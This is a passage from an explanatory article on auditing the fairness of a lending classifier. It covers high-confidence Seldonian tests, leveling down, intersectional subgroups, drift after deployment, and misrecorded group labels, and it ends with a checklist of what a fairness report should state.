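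The test guarantees that the algorithm has at most the chosen probability of returning a classifier that violates the constraint. This holds for any type of model, because the test data had no influence on the candidate. For the ratio, Thomas and colleagues calculate separate intervals for the two selection rates and combine them. The strict version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of outcomes between fixed limits. A "quasi-Seldonian" version uses Student's t-test, whose assumptions are only approximately true.

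The strict version needs a lot of data. If the lender tested on all 1,500 applicants, the classifier would need an observed ratio of about 0.97 to pass using Hoeffding's inequality, compared with 0.87 above. With 750 test applicants and A's selection rate still at 56%, no selection rate for B would pass. In one of the paper's examples, a regression on artificial data, the strict version needed about 300,000 examples to return a solution more than half the time, while the approximate version needed about 10,000.

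Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict whether each would have a grade average of at least 3.0, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They required a ratio of at least 0.8 for disparate impact, allowed false negative rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points for equal opportunity, and ran 250 trials at each training size. Both Seldonian versions kept the violation rate below the 5% target at every size. Fairlearn and Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraints often returned unfair classifiers when data was scarce, even under the criteria they were designed for. The Seldonian versions were sometimes less accurate and often returned no classifier on small samples, but with enough data they came close to the best alternatives.

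*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) extends the approach to transformed versions of the data that other developers then train on. Its method can also return "No Solution Found".

That answer is the most useful feature of these algorithms, provided that the developer accepts it. If the developer keeps changing settings and rerunning the test on the same data until a candidate passes, the failure probability is no longer 5%. In 20 independent tests of classifiers that each just violate the constraint, at least one would pass 64% of the time. For a lender with a few thousand applicants, the approximate test is the realistic option, and calibrated constraints can help the lender find a candidate that will pass.

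### Equality at the better-off group's expense

You can't tell from a ratio of 0.8 whether the lender approved 39 more people in B or refused 98 more in A. If it refused the 98 with the lowest scores, about 56 of them would have repaid, and nobody in B would be better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that fairness methods often level down, making one or all groups worse off, and that researchers seldom measure or report enough to justify this. They propose setting minimum rates for each group instead. Their objection is strong when refusal causes harm and approvals aren't scarce, as in screening for a disease.

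It is weaker in other settings. An employer with 50 vacancies can't hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from the other. Some of A's advantage may also be an error worth correcting. The lender approves 20% of A's defaulters and 15% of B's, and refusing a few more of A's defaulters would protect them from loans they can't repay. The most accurate classifier within a given tolerance usually moves both cut-offs, so some loss in A is expected. A developer who rules out any loss in A will need more approvals in B or a wider tolerance.

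Reporting only the TPR gap can make very different classifiers look nearly the same. The credit-card experiment in *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* used the records of 30,000 people in Taiwan, with gender as the sensitive attribute. An ordinary random forest had an average TPR gap of 1.7 points and refused 6% of the people who would have paid. The classifier with both guarantees had an average gap of 2.5 points and refused 70% of them. The fairness constraint didn't cause the higher refusal rate, because a classifier with only the limit on defaulters also refused 70%.

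The warning sign is a fall in either group's TPR or selection rate compared with the unconstrained model. The lender can check for this by running both models on the same held-out applicants and counting how many people in each group lose approval and how many gain it.

### Subgroups that combine attributes

A classifier can be equal by race and by sex and still treat one combination very badly. Suppose half of each group in the lending example are women, and the classifier approves these shares:

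| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every comparison on a single attribute gives a ratio of 1, but women in B are approved a seventh as often as women in A.

Kearns and colleagues proposed a criterion for such cases. As Ferrara and colleagues describe it, the criterion multiplies the gap between a subgroup's selection rate and everyone else's by the subgroup's share of the population, and limits the result. Women in B are a sixth of the applicants and the gap is 48 points, so the weighted gap is 8 points, which would exceed most limits. But if the lender refused all 15 members of a subgroup that makes up 1% of applicants and approved half of everyone else, the weighted gap would be only half a point. Ferrara and colleagues cite this as a weakness, since small subgroups get little protection. The weighting does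 have a practical reason, because a measured gap in a tiny subgroup is mostly noise.

Their own method adapts the test to the amount of data. It compares the subgroup with everyone else, using a normal approximation if each group has at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. With fewer, it uses a Bayesian calculation that adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts, draws many plausible pairs of rates and reports the range that contains 95% of the gaps between them. On standard data sets, they found that combining just two attributes was enough for the usual measures to show unfairness that was not statistically significant.

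They also calculate how large a subgroup must be for the test to detect a disparity. When a classifier refuses half of all applicants, as the lender's does, the test detects a disadvantage in a subgroup of ten only if at least nine are refused. When it refuses 90%, the subgroup must have at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused.

The lender should therefore list the subgroups it couldn't assess instead of counting them as passes, and combine several years of data for them if it can. It should also expect false alarms, because testing 40 subgroups at the 5% level produces about two even when all the rates are equal. A gap that reappears in a new sample is a sign of a real problem.

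### Changes after deployment

A held-out sample represents the applicants of one period. If the population changes, the disparate impact ratio can fall even if each group's TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose the base rate in B drops from 40% to 30% in a recession, while its TPR stays at 0.70 and its FPR at 0.15. B's selection rate becomes 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.315, and the ratio falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

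TPRs can change too, because they depend on which people repay. Suppose 150 of B's 200 repayers have long credit histories and the lender approves 80% of them, while it approves 40% of the other 50, who have short histories. This gives the TPR of 0.70. If half of B's repayers later have short histories, the TPR falls to 0.60. The guarantees in training don't cover either change, because all three methods rely on future applicants resembling past ones. The limits in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* help only if the developer can say how much the population will change.

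Selection rates give the earlier warning, since the lender doesn't have to wait for repayment records. But monthly figures are too noisy to use alone. With 100 applicants from A and 50 from B, an observed ratio of 0.875 would have an interval of 0.63 to 1.22. The lender could track a running total over several months, along with the mix of applicants in each group. Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. The "anytime-valid" statistics that Hays and colleagues use would suit monitoring, because they remain correct however often someone looks at the results.

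When the lender retrains its model, it should compare the old and new versions on the same applicants, the kind of paired comparison that *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* examines. Suppose that, of 500 applicants in B, the new version approves 25 whom the old one refused and refuses 10 whom the old one approved. B's selection rate rises by 3 points, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. If the lender tested the versions on separate samples of 500, the margin would be 6 points and the improvement could be due to chance.

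### Wrong or missing group records

These checks all assume that the lender knows which group each person belongs to. If it records some people in the wrong group at random, each recorded group is a mixture of the two, and the measured rates are closer together than the true ones. The lender's true ratio is 0.66. With 10% of each group misrecorded, the measured ratio would be 0.74, and with 20% it would be 0.80. A lender with bad enough records would therefore appear to meet the floor without changing any decisions.

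Training on such records has the same problem. If 10% of each group were misrecorded and the lender trained to a recorded ratio of 0.8, the true ratio would be 0.74, assuming A's true selection rate stayed the same.

The lender can correct the measurement if it verifies group membership for a random subsample. As long as the recording errors are unrelated to the decisions within each group,

true gap = measured gap / (share of A among those recorded as A − share of A among those recorded as B)

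When 10% of group memberships are misrecorded, the measured gap is 14.5 points and the two shares are 94.7% and 18.2%. The formula divides the measured gap by the difference between the shares, 0.765, which recovers the true gap of 19 points.

Errors in group labels are often related to the decisions, and then they can bias the ratio in either direction. A lender that infers race from names and addresses will make more mistakes in mixed neighbourhoods, where incomes and approval rates may also differ. Missing records can also bias the ratio. If 50 of B's refused applicants didn't state their group, B's measured selection rate would be 185/450, or 41%, and the ratio would rise to 0.73. A difference in the share of missing records between approved and refused applicants is a sign of this problem. The lender can then calculate the ratio twice, assigning the missing people to groups in the most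 and least favourable ways, to check whether its conclusion holds both times.

### What a report should state

- The criterion, the decision that counts as positive, the tolerance and the reason for choosing it.
- The source, dates and size of the held-out sample, with the number of repayers in each group and the method for estimating repayment among refused applicants.
- Each group's selection rate, TPR and FPR, with the counts behind them.
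- The ratio or gap with its confidence interval, and whether the classifier passed, failed or had an inconclusive result.
- The number of models compared, and whether the held-out sample influenced the choice.
- The number of people in each group who gained or lost an approval compared with the unconstrained model.
- The subgroups tested, and those too small to assess.
- How the developer obtained group membership, the share of records missing and the estimated error rate.
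- The date of the next check and the result that would trigger retraining.
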